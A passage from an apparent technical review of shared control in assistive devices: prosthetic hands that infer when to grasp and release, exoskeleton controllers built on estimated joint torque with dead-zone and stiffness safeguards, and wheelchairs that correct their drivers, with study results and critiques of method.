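The same network had lifted objects in only 57% of trials in unfamiliar simulated rooms. The simulated wrist followed a fixed path and lifted at a set time, whereas participants could adjust their position and wait for the fingers to close. This probably explains part of the improvement, although the objects and the criteria for success also differed.

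### Why letting go is harder to infer

The simulation study covered only grasping. More varied images can make a hand less sensitive to the colour of a table, but they don't solve the main problem with release, which is that the same image can fit opposite intentions.

Someone who moves an empty prosthetic hand up to an object and pauses probably wants to pick it up. Holding an object near a table is much weaker evidence that the wearer wants to put it down, because they may be steadying a jar while the other hand unscrews the lid, or pouring from a bottle into a glass. In either case, a hand programmed to release objects near a table could open too soon.

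The same rule can also leave the hand closed when the wearer wants it to open. If the wearer holds out a cup for a friend to take, there may be no table in view. The friend's hand might appear in the image and their pull might change the fingertip forces, but a network trained only on releases onto a table has no examples that link those signals to letting go.

Demonstrations of handovers would help, but the network would still have to distinguish a friend taking the cup from a child grabbing it. Shi and colleagues' 2025 study and the study by Alessi and colleagues each included a handover, but in both the prosthesis received the object.

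Mistakes in releasing can also do more harm than mistakes in grasping. If the hand fails to close, the wearer can usually try again, but if it opens early, it may drop a cup and break it.

### Letting the user decide when to release

Zaman, Shi and Jiang (2025), in *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures*, kept the automatic grasp but added an explicit signal for release. The wearer operates the hand by flapping the elbow, with an IMU strapped just above it. The software detects large, rapid swings in acceleration, which ordinary arm movements are less likely to produce. In a preliminary test with 15 people, the elbow flap and a shoulder shrug each worked 95% of the time, and shaking the wrist worked 88%. Ten participants preferred the elbow flap.

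Twelve of these people then compared three modes. In the autonomous mode, the network from the 2025 study by Shi and colleagues controlled both grasp and release. In the manual mode, each elbow flap switched the hand between open and closed. In the hybrid mode, the network controlled the grasp. Once the fingertip forces had risen and levelled off, indicating a secure grip, the software paused the network, and the participant opened the hand with an elbow flap.

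Each person attempted 15 grasps and 15 releases per mode, using a sponge ball, a box of screws and a full mustard bottle. Ratings are out of 5.

| Measure | Autonomous | Hybrid | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 85.9% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Grasp success | 93.3% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| Release success | 77.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Feeling of control | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.17 |
| Reliability | 2.58 | 3.58 | 4.17 |
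| Responsiveness | 3.33 | 3.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of use | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Preferred for daily use | 4.5 people | 4.5 people | 3 people |

The autonomous mode was weakest at inferring when to release, failing in about 37 of 168 releases but only 12 of 180 grasps. Grasp success did not differ significantly between the modes. Adding one explicit signal for release raised release success to the manual level.

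All of these releases were onto a table, as in the demonstrations used to train the network. Zaman and colleagues argue that releasing in mid-air is harder for such a system, but they did not test this. The 78% may therefore overestimate how well the autonomous mode would work in daily life, where people also hand things to each other.

#### Why some people still preferred the autonomous mode

The participants rated the autonomous mode lowest for control and reliability, yet more of them chose it than the manual mode. The difference is small: if one person had chosen manual instead of autonomous, the totals would have been 3.5 for autonomous, 4.5 for hybrid and 4 for manual. The half votes come from people who couldn't decide between two modes. The study shows that some people will choose a mode over which they feel little control, but it gives no good evidence that people prefer autonomy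 in general.

Speed and effort may explain some of those choices. The researchers did not record times systematically, but they estimated that grasping and releasing an object took 2 to 3 seconds in the autonomous mode, 1 to 2 seconds longer than that in the hybrid mode, and 5 to 6 seconds in the manual mode. On a ten-point workload scale, the autonomous mode had the lowest physical demand, at 3.3, compared with 5.2 for the manual mode. The hybrid mode required the least overall effort.

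Novelty may also have helped the autonomous mode. Several participants were fascinated by how human its movements looked, and none had time to get used to it or to tire of its mistakes. Eleven of the 12 were able-bodied people in their twenties, who could take the hand off after the session. Mistakes in the laboratory also mattered much less than they would at home, where a user might drop a hot drink rather than a sponge ball.

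The twelfth participant was a 61-year-old man born with underdeveloped hands. He was most comfortable with the manual mode because it was predictable, but said he would prefer the autonomous mode for daily use if it became more reliable. He also informally tried a version in which a gesture immediately reversed whatever the hand was doing, and liked it better than the other three.

The hybrid mode also had drawbacks. Some participants found the automatic finger movements unsettling, others found it tiring to gesture for every release, and one was confused that the grasp was automatic but the release was manual. A user could also trigger a release by accident, for example by jerking their elbow while carrying a cup. Short trials at a table give little indication of how often that would happen in a kitchen or on a crowded bus.

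## Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton's motor turns a joint that the wearer's muscles are also turning. Lifting a bag might take 8 newton-metres of torque at the elbow. If the motor supplies 2, the muscles supply only 6, but if it applies those 2 in the wrong direction, the muscles must supply 10. A wearer who is stronger than the motor can overcome the error, but the task then takes more effort than it would without the device. The user of a prosthetic knee can't correct a wrong torque this way because they have no muscles across the joint.

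*An identification method of human joint interaction torque* describes the wearer and the exoskeleton as a closed loop in which each moves the other. Sensors on the frame therefore record movement that the motor partly caused. Similarly, a robot arm's help changes the joystick pushes from which it infers the user's goal.

The wearer's torque is useful evidence of intent because it shows which way they are trying to turn the joint and how hard, and the controller does not need a list of possible goals. But fully paralysed legs produce no voluntary torque, so a device like the ReWalk moves them through preset steps.

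### From one task to many

Many controllers need information about the task in advance. *General Performance Guarantee for Human Torque Estimation-Based Task-Agnostic Assistive Exoskeleton Control* (Hoang, Berret and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of controllers that need a path to follow, a target to reach for, or the weight of the load. Such controllers can be effective at their own task but awkward at others.

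Leg exoskeletons often identify the activity and then the phase of the stride, as powered prostheses do. This suits long treadmill walks better than daily life, where people typically walk only four steps at a time, according to *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues, 2024).

Molinaro and colleagues dispensed with both steps. Their software estimates the torque that the wearer's hips and knees are producing, which biomechanists call the biological joint moment, and the motors add a share of it. *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics* (2026) gives the general form of such a controller:

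τ_exo(t) = F{K · τ_est(t − D)}

Here τ_est is the estimated torque, K is the share of it that the motor supplies, D is a delay and F is a smoothing filter. Molinaro and colleagues set K to 0.20 at the hip and 0.15 at the knee, so if the wearer's hip is producing 60 newton-metres, the motor adds 12. They delayed the hip torque by 100 milliseconds, which lets the motor do more useful work. They delayed the knee torque by 50 milliseconds, the shortest delay possible on their system.

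To train the estimator, the researchers recorded 15 people doing 28 activities, including lunging, running and tug of war. They used motion capture and force plates to determine the true torques, and trained a neural network to predict them from motion sensors and pressure insoles on the exoskeleton. The final network was trained on 19 of the activities. After level walking, the most useful recordings were of people standing still in various poses, from which the network learned to predict almost no torque for upright standing.

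Ten people then tested the device without individual calibration. The network's estimates had an average R² of 0.83 and were just as accurate for the nine activities left out of its training. They were more accurate than those of a conventional method, even though the researchers had given that method the correct activity and phase. In eight new tasks, including burpees and a mimed basketball layup, R² fell as low as 0.24 at the hip, but the device still assisted in the right direction.

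Compared with wearing the device with its torque set to zero, using the controller reduced energy use by 8.0% to 19.7% in four activities and the work done by the wearer's leg joints by 5.3% to 15.7% in six others. Running and lifting a weight took less energy than without an exoskeleton, but level walking took 8.0% more, probably because of the device's weight.

### Training on a simulated body

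Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained a hip exoskeleton's controller in simulation, without recording people in the exoskeleton. They simulated a body with 208 muscles wearing the device and trained three neural networks together. One imitated recordings of a person walking, running and climbing stairs, another activated the muscles to produce those movements, and the third controlled the exoskeleton and was rewarded for reducing muscle activity. Training took eight hours on one graphics processor.

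The finished controller reads the angle and speed of each thigh from an IMU and outputs a torque 100 times a second. It doesn't identify the activity or estimate the wearer's torque. Eight able-bodied people used 24.3% less energy walking, 13.1% less running and 15.4% less climbing stairs than without the exoskeleton.

These savings are larger than those of Molinaro and colleagues, but they don't show that simulation produces better controllers, because this device had motors only at the hips and its wearers had no knee motors to carry. Thigh motion also gives incomplete information about what the legs are doing. For example, someone squatting can shift their weight to the left leg while both knees stay equally bent. Molinaro and colleagues' network detected such shifts, but a controller that reads only thigh motion would probably miss them.

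### What followed

In *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026), a simulated person and a hip exoskeleton learned to adjust to each other. Eight healthy adults then used 19.7% less energy with the resulting controller than with the same device in passive mode. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) reports a saving of 18.3% for a second controller on the same hardware, with no detectable difference between the two controllers. Both reached the same torque limit of about 12 newton-metres, which may have determined the saving more than the training method did.

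The simulated exoskeleton applied up to 18 newton-metres of torque. The researchers lowered the limit on the real one for comfort and to stop it wobbling against the body. This wobble could not occur in the simulation, where the device was rigidly fixed to the wearer.

*Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (2026) trains a controller in simulation to reduce the wearer's joint torques, then compares the controller's output with torques measured from real people.

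Other groups worked to make torque estimates less dependent on one device or group of users. *A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that uses only joint angles and speeds, so that different hip and knee exoskeletons can share it. In *ExoLaN*, Schulze, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built the physics of the body and device into their network. On seven new users doing 21 new tasks, its mean squared error was only 7% lower than that of a network without the physics.

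Most of these tests involved healthy adults, but the approach can also help other people who still produce some torque. *Exoskeleton gait training on real-world terrain improves spatiotemporal performance in cerebral palsy* used an ankle exoskeleton that adds torque in proportion to the wearer's estimated ankle torque. In *Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks* (2026), a hip exoskeleton reduced wearers' own peak hip torque by 11.3% to 23.0% in demanding activities. Its controller gave less help with straightening the hip on the way down ramps and stairs to avoid interfering with the wearer's movement.

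### Matched, reversed and excessive assistance

Energy savings are averages over many strides or lifts, so they can hide moments when the motor worked against the wearer. Hoang and colleagues classify the assistance at each moment by comparing the torque the robot intends to apply, τ_r, with the torque the wearer is producing, τ_h:

- **Matched:** τ_r · τ_h ≥ 0 and |τ_r| ≤ |τ_h|. The robot helps without exceeding the wearer's own torque.
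- **Reversed:** τ_r · τ_h < 0. The robot opposes the wearer.
- **Excessive:** τ_r · τ_h ≥ 0 and |τ_r| > |τ_h|. The robot pushes the right way but harder than the wearer.

Wearers may have to brace against excessive assistance to stay in control, so it can cost effort just as reversed assistance does.

A device can have a high rate of matched assistance without being useful. An exoskeleton that never helps gets a perfect score, because zero torque counts as matched. The definition also suits healthy wearers better than weak ones. If a movement takes 5 newton-metres and the wearer can produce only 2, the 3 newton-metres they need from the motor count as excessive.

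Even a perfect estimate can lead to reversed assistance if the controller delays it. Suppose the wearer's hip torque changes direction twice in a stride lasting 1.1 seconds. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the motor pushes in the old direction after each change, for a total of about 18% of the stride. Molinaro and colleagues used that delay and still saved the wearer energy, perhaps because torques are small around a change of direction. The three categories don't measure how much a mismatch matters.

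### Why a smaller share is not enough

The simplest torque-based controller applies the full estimate of the wearer's torque. This produces a lot of excessive assistance even when the estimate is good, because an unbiased estimate is too high about half the time. Molinaro and colleagues applied only 20% of the estimate at the hip, which prevents most of the excess because the motor then exceeds the wearer's torque only if the estimate is more than five times the actual torque.

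Scaling the estimated torque to a fifth can't prevent reversed assistance, because it doesn't change the estimate's sign. If the wearer is producing 2 newton-metres and the software estimates −3, the unscaled controller opposes them with 3 newton-metres and the scaled one with 0.6. The opposition is weaker but happens just as often. Scaling also weakens correct help, so when the wearer produces 20 newton-metres, the motor adds only 4 even if the estimate is perfect.

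Hoang and colleagues use a dead zone instead. If the estimated torque is smaller than a threshold T, the motor gives no help. Above the threshold, it supplies the estimate less T:

τ_r = τ̂_h − sign(τ̂_h) · T if |τ̂_h| ≥ T, and otherwise τ_r = 0

τ̂_h is the estimate of the wearer's torque. The reasoning is that a small estimate could easily have the wrong sign, whereas a large one probably doesn't. This table compares the three controllers, with T set to 5 and all torques in newton-metres:

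| Wearer's torque | Estimate | Unscaled | Scaled to 20% | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −3, reversed | −0.6, reversed | 0, matched |
| 2 | 6 | 6, excessive | 1.2, matched | 1, matched |
| 20 | 18 | 18, matched | 3.6, matched | 13, matched |
| 2 | −8 | −8, reversed | −1.6, reversed | −3, reversed |

The dead zone gives much more help than scaling when the wearer is working hard. But as the last row shows, it can oppose the wearer more strongly than scaling does when an error is too large for the threshold to absorb. With these settings, that happens whenever an estimate is in the wrong direction and larger than 6.25 newton-metres.

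### A guarantee for the dead zone

The assistance is always matched if the estimate is within T of the wearer's true torque. If the true torque is positive, the estimate is at most T too high, so subtracting T leaves no more than the true torque. The estimate also stays above −T, because it is at most T below a positive number, and the motor would push the wrong way only if the estimate fell below −T. The same argument applies, with the signs reversed, when the true torque is negative.

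The probability of matched assistance is therefore at least the probability that the error is no larger than T. To calculate this, Hoang and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero. The average size of such an error is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. If L is an upper bound on that average size, then

P(matched) ≥ 2Φ(√(2/π) · T/L) − 1

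where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the probability of a value below a given point. When T = 2L, for example, √(2/π) · 2 is about 1.60, Φ is about 0.945 and the guaranteed probability is about 0.89.

A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but less help. The last column below shows the motor's torque when the estimate at the elbow is 10 newton-metres and L is 2.9, close to the average in the experiment.

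| Threshold | Guaranteed probability of matched assistance | Motor torque |
|---|---|---|
| T = L | 0.58 | 7.1 N·m |
| T = 2L | 0.89 | 4.2 N·m |
| T = 3L | 0.98 | 1.3 N·m |

Hoang and colleagues chose T = 2L. If the errors are normally distributed but may have a nonzero mean, a second version of their theorem applies, and the guarantee at T = 2L falls to about 0.78.

L comes from the estimator's average training error, plus terms for the model's complexity and the limited amount of data. The result holds with high probability if the training samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the data from actual use. Hoang and colleagues trained each estimator on three 30-second recordings of one task, but they present the result as covering unseen tasks. Successive moments of one arm movement are not independent, and lifting a load may produce muscle signals that the training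 task did not. Their tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence of generalization than the theorem.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all moments, so a controller could meet it even if most of its mismatches fell in one part of a lift, where they might matter most.

### Testing the dead zone

Hoang and colleagues first applied the method to existing recordings from 17 people, using five kinds of estimator. With the dead zone, assistance was matched at least 97% of the time for every person, joint and estimator. That is well above the guaranteed 89%, which suggests that the thresholds were higher than necessary and that lower ones would have allowed more assistance. Without the dead zone, the neural networks' assistance was matched no more than about half the time on average.

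Five healthy people then wore an arm exoskeleton called ABLE, a different machine from the leg exoskeleton of that name. EMG from eight muscles supplied the estimates for the shoulder and elbow. After training the estimator on random paths that the participants followed on a screen, the researchers tested it on four other tasks:

- tracing a star
- tracing it while holding a 1.5-kilogram load
- reaching up to one point and back down to another
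- moving a 1.5-kilogram load between two platforms

Average muscle activation was 8.9% lower with the dead zone than when the exoskeleton followed the arm without helping. It was also 6.0% lower than when the motors applied the whole estimate, even though the dead zone gave less torque, probably because participants no longer had to resist the motors' errors. Movements with the dead zone were about as smooth as without help, whereas applying the whole estimate made them jerkier in four of the five participants.

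The thresholds averaged 8.1 newton-metres at the shoulder and 5.8 at the elbow. Holding a 1.5-kilogram load 35 centimetres from the elbow, with the forearm level, takes about 5 newton-metres, so the load would not trigger help at the elbow without the added weight of the forearm. More accurate estimators would allow lower thresholds, but the best ones took more than 45 minutes to train for each person, while the one used in the experiment took less than five.

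The result is promising, but the test had only five participants, and one of them did not show less muscle activation with help than without it. The comparison was also with wearing an exoskeleton that gave no help, rather than with a bare arm. On the recordings, the dead zone gave both more matched assistance and more help than scaling, but no one has yet compared the two while wearing this exoskeleton.

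### Becoming softer when the prediction is doubtful

Some exoskeletons predict where the joint should go and pull it there like a spring. A stiffer spring helps more when the prediction is right but is harder to resist when the prediction is wrong, so a controller can lower the stiffness when a prediction is doubtful.

Changing the stiffness has risks of its own. Suppose the elbow is 0.2 radians (about 11°) from its predicted position and the stiffness jumps from 10 to 50 newton-metres per radian. The torque on the arm jumps from 2 to 10 newton-metres, although neither the arm nor the prediction has moved. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control*, prevent such jumps by limiting how fast the stiffness K can rise:

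dK/dt ≤ 2(D/M) · K

D and M are the damping and inertia that the controller imitates. The stiffness can fall instantly, so the device can give way at any time. Ma and colleagues proved that, with this limit, the joint settles at its predicted position. The proof assumes the wearer applies no force, so it rules out one kind of instability but doesn't show that the wearer wants the joint to be there.

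The controller was tested on nine tasks, from hand gestures to lifting a box, with a written description of each task to help the network predict the movement. In a ten-minute test of carrying 10-kilogram loads, one person used 10.9% less energy with the exoskeleton than without it. That person moved 64 boxes with it and 67 without it, so the saving per box was about 7%.

A later elbow exoskeleton, described in *Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses a network to generate 100 possible movements for the next two seconds. The network's inputs are camera images of the whole body, a description of the task and data from sensors on the device. The controller follows the average movement. It lowers the stiffness when the 100 movements begin to spread apart, a sign of uncertainty, and raises it when they converge.

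This works only if the spread indicates how wrong the prediction is. In tests with seven new users, the spread correlated with the tracking error at 0.66, and the error was almost six times as large when the spread was high as when it was low. A high spread is therefore a useful warning, but an error that all 100 predictions share doesn't increase the spread.

The seven users lifted dumbbells with this controller and with one that adjusted stiffness only after the arm had left the predicted path. The new controller reduced the average force between arm and machine from 4.4 to 3.8 newtons with no added weight, and from 14.6 to 13.5 newtons with 5 kilograms. In a separate test, users spent 9.0% less energy lifting a 5-kilogram box with the exoskeleton than without it.

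The reductions in force may be modest partly because the controller responds conservatively. It reacts to changes in the spread rather than its size. With the published settings, going from complete agreement to the greatest measurable disagreement lowers the stiffness by only about 40%. The controller updates its predictions only twice a second, so a wearer who changes their mind may have to push against the old prediction for half a second or more.

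Designers can also check whether the situation resembles the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) adds a second classifier to detect unfamiliar sensor readings, because a trained network outputs a prediction even when a sensor has failed or the wearer is doing something new. Luo and colleagues used a simpler check that stops the motors' assistance if the hip's range of motion differs from the training pattern by more than 50%.

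*ATP* (2026) limits the energy that an arm exoskeleton can put into the movement. The controller keeps an energy budget and reduces its help when the budget runs out, even if the prediction is correct. Full help returns only after the wearer's own movement refills the budget. The paper reports tests on five able-bodied people and lists a guaranteed minimum of assistance as future work.

That minimum matters because withdrawing help can be unsafe. An able-bodied person can usually keep holding the box if the elbow motor goes slack, but someone with weak legs who relies on a knee motor may fall if it goes slack halfway down a staircase. When its estimate of such a wearer's intent is uncertain, the controller may need to keep supporting the joint but stop moving it.

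### Falls, fractures and regulation

Tagliaferri and Kang (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability*, made eight healthy adults slip while wearing a hip exoskeleton, and varied the strength and duration of its assistance. They concluded that tuning assistance to save energy is not enough to improve balance after a slip, and that designers should focus on timing and adapt it to each user.

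In the United States, the rule 21 CFR 890.3480 covers powered leg exoskeletons that people wear over paralysed or weakened limbs for medical purposes. It makes them prescription devices in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers must analyse software hazards, test the sensors, motors and any manual override, and provide training for clinicians, users and their companions. They must also run clinical tests that record adverse events and take account of the supervision and terrain for which the device is intended. The rule sets no limit on how often an exoskeleton may misjudge what its wearer wants, and it doesn't cover devices that only make healthy people stronger.

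*Clinical effectiveness and safety of powered exoskeleton-assisted walking in patients with spinal cord injury* (Miller, Zimmermann and Herbert, 2016) pooled 14 studies with 111 participants. The incidence of falls during training was 4.4%, with no resulting injuries, and the incidence of bone fractures was 3.4%. Paralysed legs lose bone density, and a wearer without sensation may not feel the frame forcing a joint out of line. Unlike the healthy volunteers in the torque experiments, wearers with paralysed legs also can't push back against a wrong movement. The review's figures come from early devices that mostly moved the legs through preset steps, often under close supervision, so they can't show how often a controller that estimates torque would injure someone at home.

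## Wheelchairs that correct their driver

A joystick gives a powered wheelchair both a direction and a speed, but other interfaces provide less information. In the experiment by Ezeh and colleagues, a head array had three switches and a sip-and-puff tube had two, and each could signal only eight directions. In *Interface-Aware Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation and Autonomy*, Argall distinguishes the signal a driver intends from the one the interface registers, a difference that ordinary controllers ignore.

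A shared-control chair compares the driver's command with what its sensors detect. The chair described in Carlson and Demiris's *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* does this ten times a second. Its software calculates the area the chair would sweep in the next tenth of a second, adds a margin that grows with speed, and checks the result against a laser scan. If something is in the way, the software tries directions on alternate sides of the joystick's, up to 45° away, and picks the first clear one. The chair then turns that way and slows in proportion to the change in direction. Because the search starts from the driver's direction, the chair tends to pass a post on the side the driver chose, which averaging two commands doesn't ensure.

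### Walls, doorways and tables

Obstacle avoidance alone is not enough for a wheelchair, because people often want to go up to obstacles or through the gaps between them. A chair 65 centimetres wide has only 5 centimetres to spare on each side in a 75-centimetre doorway. A 10-centimetre safety margin, which is sensible beside a wall, would stop the chair from going through. A chair that keeps its distance from furniture also can't bring its driver up to a table.

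Carlson and Demiris report that the obstacle avoidance on NavChair, a 1990s smart wheelchair with 12 ultrasonic sensors, needed at least 18 centimetres of clearance to get through gaps 70% of the time. NavChair therefore had separate behaviours for avoiding obstacles, passing through doors and following walls. Either the driver has to select the behaviour, or the software has to infer whether the driver means to approach an object. Someone steering at a door frame may be aiming for the opening or may have drifted off course, and the sensors detect the same frame in both cases.

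Carlson and Demiris gave their software a map with three doorways marked on it. Each doorway gets a confidence score:

C = exp(−d) · exp(−2|Δ| / π)

Here d is the distance to the doorway in metres, and Δ is the angle in radians between the chair's heading and the direction of the doorway. The chair selects the doorway with the highest score, but helps the driver through it only if that score is above 0.2. A chair heading straight for a doorway reaches this score 1.6 metres away, and one heading 30° to the side of it does so at 1.3 metres.

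The software then plans a smooth path that meets the opening squarely, and blends the driver's command with the one that would follow the path:

motor command = G · (C · machine + (1 − C) · driver)

G is the strength of the driver's push multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the push and the planned path. A full push along the path gives full speed, a full push 60° away from it gives half speed, and any push at right angles stops the chair. The driver can therefore always stop, and the chair never goes faster than the driver asks.

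The same rule can hinder a driver who doesn't want to go through the doorway. A chair passing half a metre to the side of a door still scores 0.22. If the driver pushes straight on along the corridor while the planned path bends into the room, the chair will slow down for no reason the driver can see. The score also depends on the chair's position and heading rather than directly on the joystick, so when the machine turns the chair toward a doorway, it raises its own confidence score for that doorway. The same feedback can occur when a robot arm infers a goal from movement it has partly caused.

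Marking doorways on a map in advance is practical at home but not in an unfamiliar building. In *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation*, Argall (2016) tested a doorway module that had to choose among several doors the chair itself had detected.

### Learning how a driver misses

Eric Demeester and colleagues used Bayesian updating to infer the path a driver is trying to follow. Their user model can include the driver's habitual errors, whereas a score based on distance and angle is calculated the same way for every driver.

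Suppose one doorway is straight ahead and another is 20° to the left, with equal priors, and the driver pushes 14° to the left. If the model assumes the driver's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 8°, the left-hand doorway gets a probability of 0.78. But suppose past drives show that this driver's hand drifts 12° to the left on average. A 14° push is then close to what the software should expect if the driver is aiming straight ahead, and the doorway straight ahead gets a probability of 0.92.

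The correction works only if the drift stays the same. A new armrest, a tired arm or a change in medication could alter it, and a chair still correcting for the old drift would steer to the wrong side.

Demeester's group also compared ways of acting on the estimate. The software can follow the plan that best explains the input, or the plan that is most probable when the priors are included. A third method weighs all the plans at once, as hindsight optimization does for robot arms.

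Ezeh and colleagues used a simpler user model for switches. When a driver signalled a turn, the software assumed that any direction within a range might be acceptable. It treated a signal to go straight as meaning exactly straight ahead, because allowing a range had made the chair turn when people clearly wanted to go straight.

### Fewer collisions, and eyes off the road

Carlson and Demiris tested their chair with 21 able-bodied people, who drove a lap of an office through three doorways. The narrowest left 10 centimetres of clearance in total. The participants drove with one hand and played a reaction game on a screen with the other. Half drove with assistance first, and the other half drove without it first.

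Without assistance, 16 of the 21 people hit something. With assistance there was one collision, when a wheel bearing broke. The unassisted lap took 32.6 seconds on average, and the assisted lap took 3.7 seconds longer. Only three people were faster with assistance. They had lost time on the unassisted lap because they crashed head-on and had to reverse.

Assistance also left people more attention for the game. At doorways and in cluttered spaces, their average reaction time fell from 706 to 521 milliseconds, and across the lap their wrong responses fell from 9.2% to 6.6%. In open space the difference in reaction time was not significant. Their joystick movements became smoother, and their gaze moved around less. An earlier eye-tracking study of this collaborative approach, *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction*, had found the opposite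 effect on visual attention. Carlson and Demiris suggest that drivers became more comfortable once the chair could also avoid obstacles.

The game was meant to distract drivers, so they crashed more often than attentive drivers would. The test is still fair, since people often drive a wheelchair while talking or looking along a shelf. *Increasing robotic wheelchair safety with collaborative control* (2010) likewise found that a distracting task made most unassisted drivers crash, and concluded that even proficient drivers can benefit from assistance under a heavy workload.

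One experienced wheelchair user with arthritis and a chronic pain condition also drove the course. She had two minor crashes without assistance and none with it. With assistance, her reaction time away from doorways fell from 1,032 to 541 milliseconds. She could still get close enough to a water cooler to get a drink, so the chair was not preventing crashes by keeping her away from objects.

However, she found that it sometimes "overcompensated" when it predicted a collision. It also failed to detect overhanging tabletops, because its laser scanned a single horizontal plane. This is worrying because eye tracking showed that her gaze moved around over 40% less with assistance, and a driver who has learned to rely on the chair to avoid obstacles is less likely to notice one that it can't detect.

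### A trial from 2025

In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a newer design. The driver picks a destination on a screen and the chair plans a route to it. If the driver moves the joystick, the software averages the route with the path the joystick would produce, and gives the joystick more weight the more often the driver uses it. A second planner then follows the averaged path while avoiding obstacles, whereas a plain blend does not check for collisions after averaging.

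Twenty-one people without impairments drove about 25 metres along a corridor, zigzagging between whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. Each made two runs per mode.

| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Joystick use | 61% | none | 14% |

Shared control was as fast as full autonomy and far safer, and it took much less joystick work than manual driving. The evidence that it prevents collisions is weaker than the totals suggest. The difference between 18 and 27 collisions was not statistically significant, and everyone drove manually first and with shared control last, so practice could explain the difference. Collisions also ended nine runs early, five of them in the shared mode, and Xu and colleagues left those runs out of the average times.

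The 158 collisions reflect how the autonomous planner drove: it took the shortest route and cut close to obstacles. People who could nudge it with a joystick prevented most of the damage, so in this corridor drivers corrected the wheelchair at least as much as it corrected them.

Most powered wheelchairs on sale do not share control with their driver, and most have no sensors for mapping or avoiding obstacles. Xu and colleagues describe WHILL's self-driving chairs, which carry passengers at some airports, and the camera-equipped Cyberwork chair as autonomous, without shared control.

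### When the interface is the problem

A wheelchair can help more when its interface limits what the driver can express. In the simulator study by Ezeh and colleagues, neither linear blending nor the joint probability method significantly improved driving with a joystick, which able-bodied people already handled well. Assistance mattered more with the sip-and-puff switch, which was so hard to use that three of the 13 people recruited couldn't finish the task with it. The joint probability method reduced sip-and-puff collisions to about the level of unaided joystick driving.

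Drivers' preferences also depended on the interface. With the head array, they generally preferred linear blending, perhaps because it restricted them less. With sip-and-puff, they rated the joint method significantly more useful than no help. Neither method changed how hard drivers felt they were working. A companion study, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), found the joint method safer than blending, particularly for novices. The two studies do not show that either method is better overall. In *Prediction of user preference over shared-control paradigms for a robotic wheelchair*, Erdogan and Argall (2017) studied how to predict which form of sharing a given driver will prefer.

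Very slow interfaces also cause delays. One early brain-controlled chair stopped at each intermediate point to wait for the next command, and on some trips it spent more time stopped than moving. Sinyukov and Padır, in *A novel shared position control method for robot navigation*, designed a controller that starts moving while it is still inferring the destination.

### Steering by brain signals

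Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia*, trained three men with spinal cord injuries to steer a wheelchair through electrodes on the scalp. The men imagined moving both hands to turn one way and both feet to turn the other, and software called a decoder classified their brain signals as "left" or "right". When the driver gave no command, the chair kept going forward, and its navigation software steered it around obstacles.

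The driving could improve if the user learned to produce clearer signals, the researchers recalibrated the decoder, or the navigation made up for poor commands. Tonin and colleagues reported on all three.

The youngest participant, aged 26, trained for five months, and his accuracy rose from 45% to 95%. The 56-year-old's accuracy rose from 43% to 98% in seven sessions, then dropped sharply and recovered to 74%. The 59-year-old averaged 68% with no upward trend. In the two who improved, the brain patterns for the two imagined movements also became easier to tell apart, and correct commands came faster. This is good evidence that they learned something, but the separation between the patterns is not a pure measure of learning, because it was calculated from the signal features that the current decoder used, and recalibration could change those features.

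The researchers recalibrated the decoder six times for the youngest man, mostly in the first two weeks. His accuracy rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points in sessions with a new decoder and fell by 2.0 in the others. This is hard to interpret because a beginner might have been improving quickly in those early weeks anyway. Recalibration made no clear difference for the 59-year-old and probably caused the 56-year-old's setback. His new decoder relied on a different frequency band, so the feedback he had learned to control no longer behaved the same way.

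The men then drove through a cluttered clinical space with four waypoints. Repeating the course without navigation help would have taken too long, so Tonin and colleagues simulated those runs from each man's accuracy and command speed. The table gives the average share of waypoints reached.

| Participant | Real drive, with help | Simulated, with help | Simulated, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
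| Aged 26 | 95% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Aged 56 | 73% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Aged 59 | 45% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

In the simulation, help added 15 percentage points for the most accurate driver and 30 or more for the other two. With help, the simulated results are close to the real ones, which makes the estimate believable. But a simulated driver with a fixed error rate can't adapt to an unassisted chair as a person might.

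The navigation could keep the chair off the furniture, but the driver still had to tell it when to turn. The final waypoint required a well-timed turn into a corridor, which the youngest man managed in 80% of his attempts, the 56-year-old in 20% and the 59-year-old never. The 59-year-old gave no command for 83% of his driving time, which Tonin and colleagues count as time when the navigation was in charge. Some of this may have been deliberate, since giving no command was also the way to go straight.

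### Stopping, refusing and veering

Most of these drivers were young and able-bodied. Researchers in British Columbia worked with ten care-home residents aged 62 to 98, all with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Five had previously been refused a powered wheelchair. A hidden operator with a second joystick played the part of the software, which let the researchers compare three kinds of help without building them:

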